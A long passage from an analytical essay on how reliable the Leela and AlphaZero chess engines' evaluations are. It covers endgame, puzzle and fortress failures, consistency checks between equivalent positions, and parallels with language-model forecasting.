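To connect this with chess, they used a position that imitates Nim. On the right side of the board, whoever has to move loses. On the left, the players have a few spare pawn moves, so the game depends on who runs out first. White wins by advancing a pawn from c3 to c4. The policy gave this move a probability of 20.7 percent and gave a2–a4, a losing move, 50.4 percent. The value head rated c4 at 0.806 and a4 at −0.632, and the search found the winning move within a few nodes.

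Zhou and Riis take this as a sign that Leela struggles with parity, but their results support only part of that claim. The policy chose badly, while the value head, which failed completely in large games of Nim, evaluated the chess position correctly. The position has so few spare moves that the network may simply have learned the pattern. A fair test would use many such positions with more and more spare moves, to see where the value head starts to fail. In the Alberta results, the strong policy had its highest error rate in endings with one pawn each, which often depend on who runs out of useful moves. This is compatible with a weakness in handling parity but doesn't show that parity is the reason for the errors.

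#### A mate in five

The third position comes from a game between Stockfish 12 and Leela. White can force mate in five, starting with a move to c2, but Leela failed to find it after searching more than a million nodes. Zhou and Riis attribute this to the policy, which assigned a higher probability to a check on a5.

The first move can't have been the obstacle, though. It had the second-highest prior, 16.5 percent against 35.9 percent for the check, and nearly the same value, 0.27 against 0.29. A move with such a prior gets its first visit almost immediately. More likely, the search missed one of the four moves White still needs after the first, since a very low prior for any of them could have kept the search from trying it. The paper gives priors only for the first move, and testing this explanation would require them for the whole mating line. According to Zhou and Riis, an alpha-beta engine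 would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

#### Plaskett's puzzle

Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed endgame, produced a similar failure on a larger scale. In a 2021 test, Leela searched 60 million nodes without finding the forced mate, and spent 92.5 percent of the search on another move.

That left up to 4.5 million nodes for all the alternatives, thousands of times the size of the search that solved most of the Alberta positions. So the search's direction was a bigger problem than its size. We can't tell from the 92.5 percent alone whether the policy or the value head misdirected it, because PUCT uses both. In a long combination, a low prior and a poor value tend to go together. Until the search reaches the end of the line, the side that has sacrificed material appears to be losing.

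#### Champions and experts

It is debatable whether an engine should be expected to solve such problems. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in any legal position. Their example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and, say, 100 heaps of one. The first player takes both counters from the large heap. Each of the 100 remaining moves then removes one counter, so the first player takes the last one and wins. A program that has learned only this opening move is a champion on this board, even if it can't tell odd from even in any other position.

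Self-play trains an engine to win games, since it practises the positions its own games lead to. Tournament results also measure its ability to win games. A user who pastes in a composed study, or a position from a beginners' game, is relying on the engine to judge positions it may rarely have practised.

### Fortresses

A fortress is a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break, however much material it has. The position's true value is a draw, but it has nearly every feature that usually predicts a win.

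In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero itself on such positions. Outsiders can't do this, but most of the team was from Google DeepMind. They retrained the program and assembled two sets of puzzles. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, most of which require several correct moves in a row. The Penrose set tests whether the evaluation is right, using 53 positions that include fortresses and variations on a puzzle associated with the physicist Roger Penrose. Puzzles come without the preceding moves that AlphaZero normally receives as input, so the researchers randomly removed some of that history during training.

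Given a million simulations per position, a version of AlphaZero that had trained for less than a day solved 11.8 percent of the Challenge set and 3.6 percent of the Penrose set. In Penrose's original position, White draws by moving the king to any neighbouring light square and loses with any other move. The policy spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. The value head predicted a win for White, and the search changed that to a loss.

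The fully trained version, which did about as well against Stockfish 8 as the published AlphaZero, solved 40.9 percent of the 53 Penrose positions with a million simulations. With 100 million it solved 45.3 percent, only about two more positions. The same increase in simulations raised its score on the Challenge set from 28.9 to 30.0 percent.

The Alberta mistakes mostly disappeared with a few thousand simulations, probably because search corrects a wrong value when later positions are easier to judge, for example after a pawn promotes. Errors in fortresses are probably harder to correct because the position looks much the same 20 moves later. The network repeats its error at every node, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. The rules end the game only after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and a search rarely looks that far ahead.

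Zahavy and colleagues then changed the training instead of the search, starting half of AlphaZero's self-play games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. Its score rose to 96.2 percent on the Penrose set and 76.5 percent on the Challenge set. Further changes, such as more random moves and games that began partway through a puzzle, raised the Challenge score to 94.1 percent. The Penrose score reached 100 percent when some games also started with the fifty-move count already advanced, which made the draw come sooner and so easier to learn.

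The same kind of network can therefore represent the right evaluation. It lacked training on these positions because ordinary self-play almost never produces them. Even with that training, the program learned particular fortresses rather than the general idea that a large advantage can be useless. When the researchers trained it on 36 randomly chosen Penrose positions and tested it on the other 17, it solved 88.2 percent. When they held back Penrose's original position and all its variations from training, it solved only 2 of 17, or 11.8 percent.

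Leela has shown the same weakness. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses, varied them by adding or removing pieces, and tested several Leela networks on them. Even the best network failed on some positions after a million simulations. Often the search had hardly explored the correct move, and considering several of the engine's top moves instead of only the first improved the results. In other positions, Leela found the move but misjudged the position, and more exploration can't help with that.

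Engines other than the self-play ones also have trouble with fortresses. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 15 solved 56.6 percent of the Penrose set. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, solved one more position, or 58.5 percent. The special code helped more at two minutes per position, when Crystal solved 54.5 percent and Stockfish 42.3 percent. Many of the 53 positions are variations of one another, so all these percentages reflect performance on a small number of ideas.

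### What the transformer networks have changed

The Leela failures quantified above all come from 2021 or from T60, a convolutional network the project has since replaced. The best evidence on the accuracy of the current transformers comes from a set of 10,000 tactical puzzles. An engine gets credit for a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. Monroe and colleagues tested their networks without search in two ways. In the first, the network plays the move with the highest policy probability. In the second, it evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best value. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gives AlphaZero's scores on the same set.

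| Network | Solved by policy | Solved by value |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 61.0% | 82.1% |
| Leela, convolutional, 195 million parameters | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Leela, transformer, 191 million parameters | 93.5% | 97.2% |

The transformer fails on a little over a third as many puzzles as the convolutional network of the same size, with either method. Its policy alone does slightly better than the convolutional network's value head. For all three networks, choosing by value works better than choosing by policy, as it did in position A and in the mate in two. It also takes about 20 times as much computation, because the network has to run once for every legal move.

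Like the tablebase study, the puzzle scores depend only on which move the network ranks first, so a network could solve every puzzle while giving won positions a value of 0.4. The puzzles are also nearly too easy for these networks, as Monroe and colleagues point out.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tablebase study with a transformer. A stronger network would very likely make fewer than 714 mistakes, but we can't infer how many fewer from the puzzle results, because tactical puzzles have forced solutions a few moves long, while the remaining tablebase mistakes were in positions where the outcome was decided many moves later.

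A rapid game against Stockfish in Chess.com's engine championship provides some evidence that the transformers handle fortresses better. Leela, using a transformer with 190 million parameters, built a fortress in a lost position and drew. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* reports that at a critical moment, the policy of a related network with 243 million parameters gave the only drawing move, Kg7, 92.8 percent. The network's value head forecast a 2.2 percent chance of a win, 76.3 percent of a draw and 21.5 percent of a loss. Stockfish put its own advantage at +7 after searching 11 billion nodes, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves.

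The network's value here was −0.19, much closer to a draw than any evaluation Stockfish displayed, and the network produced it without search. But this is one position, chosen by the network's developers, and related positions may have appeared in the training games. The true result is also less certain than in a tablebase, because no one has proved that the position is a draw. The main evidence is that Stockfish couldn't win.

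## Consistency: which evaluations must agree, and what a mismatch proves

We can't check Leela's evaluations of most chess positions against tablebases, forced mates or composed puzzles, and Leela plays too well for a human to correct it. We can still catch some of its errors, because the rules of chess require certain positions to have the same value. If Leela evaluates two such positions differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if we don't know the correct value of either.

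*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general way to test systems that outperform their testers. In one of its examples, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. Anyone can recognise a lower figure as a mistake without knowing anything about the teams. Software testers have used this approach since the 1990s and call it metamorphic testing. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Méndez and colleagues applied it to Stockfish, with checks that included symmetrical positions and swapped colours.

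### The rule and the four chess checks

Fluri and colleagues write a consistency rule as

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

where the *x*'s are inputs and *f* is the system under test, such as a chess engine's evaluation. *P* is a relation between the inputs that a human can verify, for example that one position is a rotation of the other. *Q* is a relation that the true answers must then satisfy, for example that they are equal. The rule is sound only if *P* guarantees *Q* for the true answers. One set of inputs that breaks a sound rule proves that the system makes mistakes, but a million sets that satisfy it don't prove that it makes none.

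For chess, Fluri and colleagues use four checks.

| Check | Where it applies | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Positions without pawns or castling rights | The value stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected |
| Colour swap | Any position | The value for the side to move stays the same when White and Black exchange roles |
| Forced move | Positions with one legal move | The value after the move is the negative of the value before |
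| Recommended move | Any position | The value after the engine's preferred move is the negative of the value before |

Board transformations work because only pawns and castling give the chessboard a direction. In positions without pawns or castling rights, the rules treat all four sides alike, so each position has up to seven equivalents: three rotations and four reflections. Swapping colours means reflecting the board so that the first rank becomes the eighth, changing the colour of every piece, passing the move to the other player and exchanging the castling rights. Both move checks have a minus sign because the other player is to move afterwards.

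Two positions are equivalent only if earlier repetitions and the no-progress count match too. If one position has already occurred twice and its rotated copy hasn't, their true values can differ, because a third occurrence is a draw. So the tester has to give both positions corresponding histories, or give neither a history.

### Which kind of value has to match

All four relations hold exactly for the game-theoretic value, provided that the recommended move preserves that value. The best move always does, but the engine's preferred move may be a blunder. Suppose Leela correctly evaluates a position as won, recommends a move that allows a draw, and correctly evaluates the new position as drawn. The evaluations don't match, yet both are right. A mismatch on this check therefore proves a mistake in at least one of three things: the evaluation before the move, the evaluation after it, or the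 move itself.

Leela's training, however, pushes its evaluations towards the self-play value, the average result when the engine plays itself. The forced-move relation holds for this value too, because with only one legal move there is no choice of moves to average over.

The self-play value also stays the same under a board transformation or colour swap, provided the engine plays both positions in the same way, but nothing guarantees that it does. If Leela defends an ending worse after a rotation, its self-play results there are worse, and accurate forecasts for the two positions would differ. Because the positions have the same game-theoretic value, different average results still mean that the engine misplays at least one of them.

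The self-play value can rise after the best move, so the recommended-move relation doesn't hold strictly for it. Fluri and colleagues don't count discrepancies of about 1/*N* as failures, where *N* is the number of half-moves left in the game. That allowance is reasonable as an average. If the forecast rises from 0.7 to 1 over the last 60 half-moves of a won game, it rises by an average of 0.005 per half-move. But the whole rise can come from one critical move, as in the earlier 70 percent example, so a jump of 0.3 after a recommended move doesn't prove that either self-play forecast was wrong.

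A fall is stronger evidence of an error than a rise, because exact self-play values never fall after the best move. If the evaluation falls, either the move wasn't the best or at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues measure the absolute difference, which treats rises and falls alike.

The search can also cause a mismatch on the move checks. In the experiments, the evaluation of a position is the Q of its best move. Before a forced move, this Q averages over all the opponent's replies that the search visited, but after the move, the evaluation is the Q of the opponent's best reply alone. In the worked example of the search, the average after eight visits was 0.33, while the best move had a Q of 0.5. Such a difference is an inconsistency in the engine's output, but it comes from averaging and shrinks as the search gets longer.

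The colour swap is probably the easiest check for Leela to pass. Its network always receives the board from the viewpoint of the side to move, so a position and its colour-swapped copy produce almost the same input. Rotating the board changes the input a lot, so the network has to learn from its training games that the value is the same.

### What a mismatch proves

Let *a* and *b* be the evaluations of two equivalent positions, *t* their common true value and *d* the difference between *a* and *b*. Then

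$$d = |a-b| \le |a-t| + |b-t|$$

The two errors add up to at least *d*, so at least one of them is *d*/2 or more. For the move checks, the same holds after reversing the sign of one evaluation.

Suppose Leela evaluates a position at 0.7 and its rotated copy at −0.1. The difference is 0.8, so at least one evaluation is off by 0.4 or more. We can't tell which from these two numbers, because −0.1 is further from the truth if the position is a win, and 0.7 is further if it is a draw.

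The larger error is exactly *d*/2 only if the true value lies halfway between the two evaluations, here at 0.3. A self-play value can be 0.3, so for that reading we can't claim more than *d*/2. A game-theoretic value can't. If *m* is the midpoint, the larger error is

$$\max(|a-t|,\,|b-t|) = \frac{d}{2} + |m-t|$$

In the example, the possible result closest to the midpoint of 0.3 is a draw, so at least one evaluation is off by 0.7 or more. The comparison accounts for only 0.4 of that error. The other 0.3 arises because no position is truly worth 0.3, which we knew before the comparison.

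A difference of more than 1 is especially serious because at least one of the two evaluations gives the wrong result even when both are rounded to the nearest of win, draw and loss.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a more general form of the bound in terms of betting. Suppose an engine gives White a 40 percent chance of having a theoretical win in one position and a 60 percent chance in an equivalent one. A gambler who can bet at these odds buys one bet that pays 0.5 units if White is winning, priced at 40 percent of the payout, and another that pays 0.5 units if White is not, also priced at 40 percent. Each bet costs 0.2 units and exactly one of them pays out, so the gambler makes a profit of 0.1 units whether or not White is winning. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and here it equals *d*/2.

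Andrews and Sarkar show that this works for any set of related forecasts. The largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked equals the smallest possible value of the largest error. In one example, a language model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a stock's return would fall in each of two adjacent ranges, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. The combined figure is 0.0334 more than the sum of the other two, so at least one of the three forecasts is off by at least a third of that, or about 0.011.

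They also point out that adding forecasts to the set can never lower this measure. A board-transformation test compares a position with all seven of its equivalents, so it gives more chances to find a large difference than a colour swap, which compares only two positions. A higher failure rate alone therefore doesn't show that an engine handles rotations worse than colour swaps.

### What agreement leaves open

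Suppose an engine evaluates *n* equivalent positions at *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. Let *t* be their common true value and *v̄* the average evaluation. The mean squared error splits into two parts, just as the value head's expected error did:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i - t)^2 = (\bar v - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2$$

The first part is the squared error of the average evaluation. The second is the variance, or how much the evaluations differ from one another. We can calculate the variance without knowing *t*, but not the squared error, so a consistency check measures only the variance.

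Suppose an engine evaluates the eight versions of a theoretically won pawnless position at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, where a win is 1 and a draw is 0. The average is 0.4 and the variance is 0.015. The squared error of the average is 0.36, so the mean squared error of the eight evaluations is 0.375. A consistency check would detect the variance, which is 4 percent of that error, but would not show that all eight evaluations are much too low. If the position were a draw, the variance would be the same, but the mean squared error would be less than half as large.

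We could remove the disagreement by averaging the eight evaluations and using 0.4 for every version. The engine would then pass every board-transformation check, and its squared error would fall from 0.375 to 0.36. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) proves a general version of this. Averaging over a set of symmetries splits any function into a part that respects them and a part that averages to zero. The true value respects the symmetries, so removing the second part can't increase the mean squared error over all versions of a position. But averaging doesn't remove any error that the versions share.

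DeepMind used these symmetries in its earlier Go programs. The rules of Go don't change when the board is rotated or reflected, so the programs trained on all eight versions of each position. During search, they also rotated or reflected each position at random before evaluating it, which averaged out some of the network's biases. Silver and colleagues dropped both steps in AlphaZero because the rules of chess are asymmetric. Chess positions without pawns or castling rights do have these symmetries, but nothing in AlphaZero's training or search makes it evaluate their rotations the same.

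#### Consistent but wrong

An evaluator that returns 0 for every position passes all four checks, because 0 equals both itself and its own negative. Like the constant forecaster in the calibration example, it passes without any chess knowledge, and it rates a position with mate in one as equal.

A simple count of material is less extreme. It gives the same result however we turn the board, and it scores both colours alike. It also changes sign correctly after a forced move, unless that move changes the material. But it would still score the side with an extra queen as better even if that side was about to be checkmated.

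Fortresses may cause the same kind of error in Leela. If the network overestimates the stronger side's chances throughout a fortress, its evaluations before and after each move can match well and all be wrong, so the move checks would not detect the error.

A perfect evaluator would pass every valid consistency check. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that this makes improvements in consistency hard to interpret in language models, because a model that becomes more accurate will usually become more consistent too. To separate the two effects, the paper compares consistency among pairs of answers with the same number correct (both, one or neither).

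We could similarly separate Leela's error into variance and shared error by using pawnless positions with six pieces, for which a tablebase would supply the true value. The positions that Fluri and colleagues generated have eight pieces, one more than the largest tablebases mentioned earlier cover.

### Agreement between policy and value

The two heads of a network can also disagree about which move is best. In several of the endgame positions above, the policy gave one move the highest probability, but the value head scored the position after another move higher. This is possible because the policy learns from search visits and the value head from game results.

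*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes why training pushes the policy and value heads towards agreement. The search favours moves with high average values, and the policy is trained on the search's visit counts, so it shifts towards moves that lead to positions the value head rates highly. This improves the policy only if the values are accurate enough. Otherwise, the heads may come to agree on a bad move. Training doesn't enforce the agreement, because no term in the loss compares the two outputs.

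The effect shows up even in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to test in every legal position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that AlphaZero quickly learned to play the game well with search, but its value predictions contradicted one another and often didn't fit its policy. Its value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited during training. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a longer account of the same work, adds that AlphaZero played considerably worse when it chose moves by policy alone. Another training method, VISA-VIS, produced a much stronger policy, though both methods reached optimal play with search. AlphaZero's weak policy was therefore avoidable, and its good results with search had hidden it.

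A disagreement between the policy and value heads proves less than a mismatch between the evaluations of equivalent positions. If two moves both win, the heads may rank different ones first without either choice being a mistake. The disagreement proves an error only if we know that the two moves lead to different results. To know that, we need a tablebase or a forced line, as in the cases in the previous section.

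### Does consistency predict accuracy?

In principle, then, an evaluator can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Most of the evidence on whether real systems behave like this comes from language models that forecast events.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models with and without step-by-step reasoning in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a later project that shares two authors with the chess work. They used ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, and compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on questions whose answers were already known. One set of questions came from prediction websites and the other from news articles.

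More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. Individual checks varied far more. The best predictor was the check that the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. On the betting-based measure, its correlation was 0.92 for the website questions and 0.71 for the news questions. For the check on events and their opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

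With so few forecasters, the negative figure could easily be chance. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that better models are better at both tasks. To show how much this might explain, they correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlations were 0.38 for the news questions and 0.55 for the website questions. The combined consistency measures correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, but not always by much.

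Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in 15 more recent models that forecast daily stock returns. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The models were also much easier to tell apart by consistency than by Brier score. The guaranteed betting profit differed by a factor of about 100 between the best and worst models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. But these results cover one narrow type of question, and some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

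More consistent models can even be less accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested whether language models give the same answer to reworded questions. Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones. The negative correlation may arise because the weakest models repeat the same wrong answer however a question is phrased, like an evaluator that returns 0 for every position.

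#### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistency caused the errors, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. Consistency improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several methods of reconciling the same set of forecasts. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. A language model without special training also removed every violation, but made the score 4 percent worse. The most accurate method, a model trained to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind each one, improved the score by 9.3 percent but left some violations. Without access to the reasoning,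 it improved the score by only 2.7 percent.

This fits the decomposition. Adjusting the numbers alone mainly removes disagreement between them, but correcting an error they share takes more information. In a chess engine, averaging evaluations over symmetries only adjusts the numbers, while a deeper search can supply the information needed to correct a shared error.

Forcing answers to agree can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In an experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), it raised a language model's accuracy on statements and their negations from 52.7 to 61.2 percent, but lowered it on paraphrases from 50.0 to 46.8 percent. This is consistent with the result about averaging, which concerns squared error. Suppose a statement is true and a model gives its two phrasings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. Replacing both with their average, 0.35, lowers the squared error but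 makes both answers wrong, because 0.35 is below 0.5.

Researchers can also train a model for accuracy and see whether it becomes more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small language model to forecast reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15 percent overall, measured by the profit a bettor could make from them. Violations of the rule for the probability that two events both happen fell by 75 percent, but the model became less consistent in the probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite.

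#### From whole models to single answers

These correlations compare whole models, but someone analysing a chess position wants to know whether Leela's evaluations of that position are likely to be right when they agree with each other.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, studied the equivalent question for two language models on finance problems. They varied each problem in ways that should not affect whether the model answered correctly, such as rewording it or reordering the options, and measured how well the answers agreed. Disagreement was a useful warning, since about 34 percent of the original answers were wrong when agreement was low, compared with about 6 percent when it was high.

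But most problems produced high agreement, so 60 percent of all wrong answers were in that group. In 78 percent of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so asking again or taking a majority vote would not have helped. These percentages don't transfer to chess, where the inputs and errors are different, but the pattern matches the decomposition. A large disagreement proves that there is an error, but agreement can't rule out a shared one.

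Asking a second model was less useful because the two models tended to fail on the same cases. Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which two models from different companies were both consistently wrong, about three and a half times the number expected if the models failed independently. Leela and Stockfish may have even more errors in common because they share training data.

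## How often Leela contradicts itself

Fluri and colleagues ran all four consistency checks on Leela in a study first posted in June 2023 and revised that October. Most pairs of evaluations nearly agreed. On every check, fewer than one position in a thousand showed a difference of more than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a win, though some of those differences were gross mistakes.

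### What the researchers tested

Fluri and colleagues used version 0.29 of Leela with a network called T807785, apparently from the T80 training run, and gave it 400 nodes per evaluation. To make the results repeatable, they switched off most of the program's parallel processing, so it evaluated one position at a time. The graphics cards still introduced a little randomness, which the researchers considered negligible. The Leela experiments would have taken 73.5 days on a single card.

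The forced-move, recommended-move and colour-swap checks each used 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. The researchers avoided openings and endgames because people have already studied those heavily. They took positions after move 15 with at least ten pieces on the board. At least six of those pieces had to be queens, rooks, bishops or knights, or at least seven if there was no queen.

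Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so for the board transformations the researchers generated 200,000 of them by placing pieces at random. Each side had a king and the same three other pieces.

Fluri and colleagues compared evaluations rather than chosen moves because, as they explain in a blog post about the study, two very different evaluators can easily pick the same move, and a tiny change in evaluation can make an engine switch between two equally good moves.

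A reader of the post objected that 400 nodes might be too few for superhuman play, in which case the failures would be weak evidence about a superhuman engine. The researchers replied that a 2021 version of Leela had a rating of roughly 3000 on a human scale with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. The reader then agreed that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with several hundred nodes. A 400-node search is still very short compared with those used in tournament play or home analysis.

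### The failure rates

The table shows how often two evaluations differed by more than a given amount when they should have matched. Evaluations range from −1 to 1.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
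| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Near equality, the centipawn formula from version 0.21.2 converts a difference of 0.05 to about 15 centipawns, which few users would notice. A difference of 0.5 is the gap between an equal position and an advantage of a pawn and a half. Differences above 0.5 occurred in about 180 positions for board transformations (0.09 percent), about 120 for recommended moves (0.03 percent), and about 40 for forced moves (0.01 percent).

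The rates for different checks aren't directly comparable. For board transformations, the researchers recorded the largest difference among several versions of each position, which gives a failure more chances to appear. If they compared each position with its seven equivalents, the average failure rate for a single rotation or reflection could be anywhere from 2.9 percent (a seventh of 20.2) to 20.2 percent. The positions in this check are also much stranger, with three pieces a side placed at random on a board without pawns. Such positions hardly ever occur in self-play, so the network has had little training on them.

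The forced-move result is useful because the searches before and after the move are almost the same size. With only one legal move, 399 of the 400 nodes in the first search already lie below that move. The main remaining change is from averaging over the opponent's replies to using the value of the best reply. This change probably accounts for many of the small differences in evaluation, and it tends to make the position look worse for the player who had to move.

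A recommended move, by contrast, shares the first search's 400 nodes with its alternatives. After it is played, the new position gets all 400. This is probably the main reason recommended moves fail three times as often as forced ones at the lowest threshold, although a legitimate rise in the evaluation after a good move can also contribute.

### Two of the failures

The clearest failure comes from a game between strong human players, in which Leela recommended the rook move Re8 for Black. Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent before the move and 0 percent after it. Re8 is a blunder that allows White to checkmate.

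Black's chance of winning was put at 68 percent, so its chance of losing was at most 32 percent, and the value on the usual scale was between 0.36 and 0.68. If Leela detected the mate after Re8, the value fell to nearly −1, a drop of roughly 1.36 or more. This would then be one of the fewer than 40 cases in which a recommended move had a difference above 1.

The search before Re8 had to divide its 400 nodes among all of Black's moves and White's replies to each. It either missed the mate or found it too late to lower the average much. The search after Re8 started with White to move, so it could use all its nodes on White's replies. In a real game, Leela would have found the mate only after playing Re8.

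The researchers use the Q of the recommended move as the evaluation of the position, so the first evaluation was certainly wrong about Re8. It may not have been wrong about the position, though, because a 68 percent chance of winning could have been reasonable if Black had another good move and played it.

In another failure, Leela evaluated a position differently when the colours were swapped, even though the same rook move wins in both versions, to h4 in one and h5 in the other. In the paper's examples, rotating the board or swapping the colours changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. The reader who had objected to the low node count tried this pair on a home computer. After about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds, Leela rated the rook move as clearly winning in both versions.

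The reader also tried a pawnless pair in which the key move is a rook check on g7 or, in the reflected position, on b7. A different Leela network gave the check its highest policy probability in both positions and rated it highly after at most 125 nodes. Fluri and colleagues replied that results for individual pairs don't necessarily carry over from one version of Leela to another. Their preliminary tests suggested that the overall results would be similar, but they hadn't tested this properly.

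### Why colour swaps almost never fail

At the 0.05 threshold, colour swaps fail about 50 times less often than recommended moves. This is most likely because of how Leela presents the board to its network.

The source code of lczerolens, a third-party library for studying Leela's networks, shows the older standard format. The first six planes contain the pieces of the player to move, and the next six contain the opponent's. The castling rights of the player to move also come first. If Black is to move, the program flips the board so that Black's pieces start at the bottom. Goudet, Joshi and Cazenave, who compare network designs for chess, describe the same order of pieces. In *Input planes for neural network*, Balaz (2020) asked on Leela's forum whether the program switches sides after each move, as AlphaZero does. Another user replied that Leela's networks always receive the board from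 White's perspective.

Swapping the colours therefore leaves the piece and castling planes unchanged. Only one of the 112 planes differs, containing ones if Black is to move and zeros if White is. If that plane had no effect on the network, both positions would get the same outputs and the search would proceed identically from each.

The remaining 0.4 percent probably comes from that plane. A slight change in the outputs can lead the search to visit a different move, and from then on the two searches explore different positions. In a sharp position, that could produce a large difference.

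This explanation assumes that T807785 uses the older format. The format can differ between networks because, according to Leela Chess Zero's *C++ interface*, the network file determines what the 112 planes contain. The release notes for version 0.25.0-rc1, quoted in the 2020 forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, describe an optional training format designed to give trivially equivalent positions the same input. If T807785 had used such a format for rotations and reflections, its evaluations should have been nearly as consistent under board transformations as under colour swaps. The failure rate was 20.2 percent, so it probably didn't use one.

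Leela thus passes the colour-swap check mostly because of how it is built, so the result reveals little about what the network has learned. If the network misjudges an attack by White, it will misjudge the same attack by Black in nearly the same way, and a colour swap won't expose the error. The result may not hold for future networks, because Leela Chess Zero has supported more flexible inputs since version 0.32 and its developers expect the input format to change.

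### Missing moves

The network normally receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one. It is unclear whether the researchers supplied these for the positions from master games. The synthetic positions had no preceding moves.

Leela has a setting for such cases, which by default fills in made-up earlier positions when a user enters a position other than the normal starting one, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 options*, a page from December 2019. Fluri and colleagues list every setting they changed, and they don't include this one. If they entered positions without the moves that led to them, and the default was still the same in version 0.29, Leela's evaluations were based partly on made-up positions.

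Omitting the move history shouldn't matter much for board transformations and colour swaps, because both versions of a position are treated the same way. It could matter for recommended moves. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) describes a game in which an early Leela network played White, and Black was threatening to pin and win the queen with the bishop move Bb4. The policy assigned Bb4 a probability of 19.3 percent when given the preceding moves, but 0.31 percent when given only the current position. Without the history, Leela searched 2,000 nodes and played a move that allowed the pin. With the history, it detected the threat and castled.

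Cooke suspected the network was using the history to see which squares the opponent had just protected. Black had moved a knight to c6, which defended b4 and so made the bishop move possible. To test this, Cooke replaced the knight move with a pawn move to a5, which also defends b4. The probability of Bb4 was again high with the history (18.4 percent) and low without it (0.74 percent). After a knight move to g6, which doesn't defend b4, the probability was low with or without the history.

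Without the history, then, a network may miss an obvious reply and recommend a blunder. If the researchers entered positions without the preceding moves, some of the recommended-move failures may have come from this and would be less likely in a real game. But Cooke tested only one opening, with a network from 2018, and a later network that other researchers had retrained without history reportedly played as well as the original. These results don't show how much difference the history makes to T807785. The same uncertainty applies when a user pastes a position into an analysis program without the moves.

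### How much longer searches help

The researchers repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of nodes.

| Difference | 1 node | 100 nodes | 200 nodes | 400 nodes | 800 nodes | 1,600 nodes | 3,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 12.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Above 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
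| Above 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.02% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Above 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

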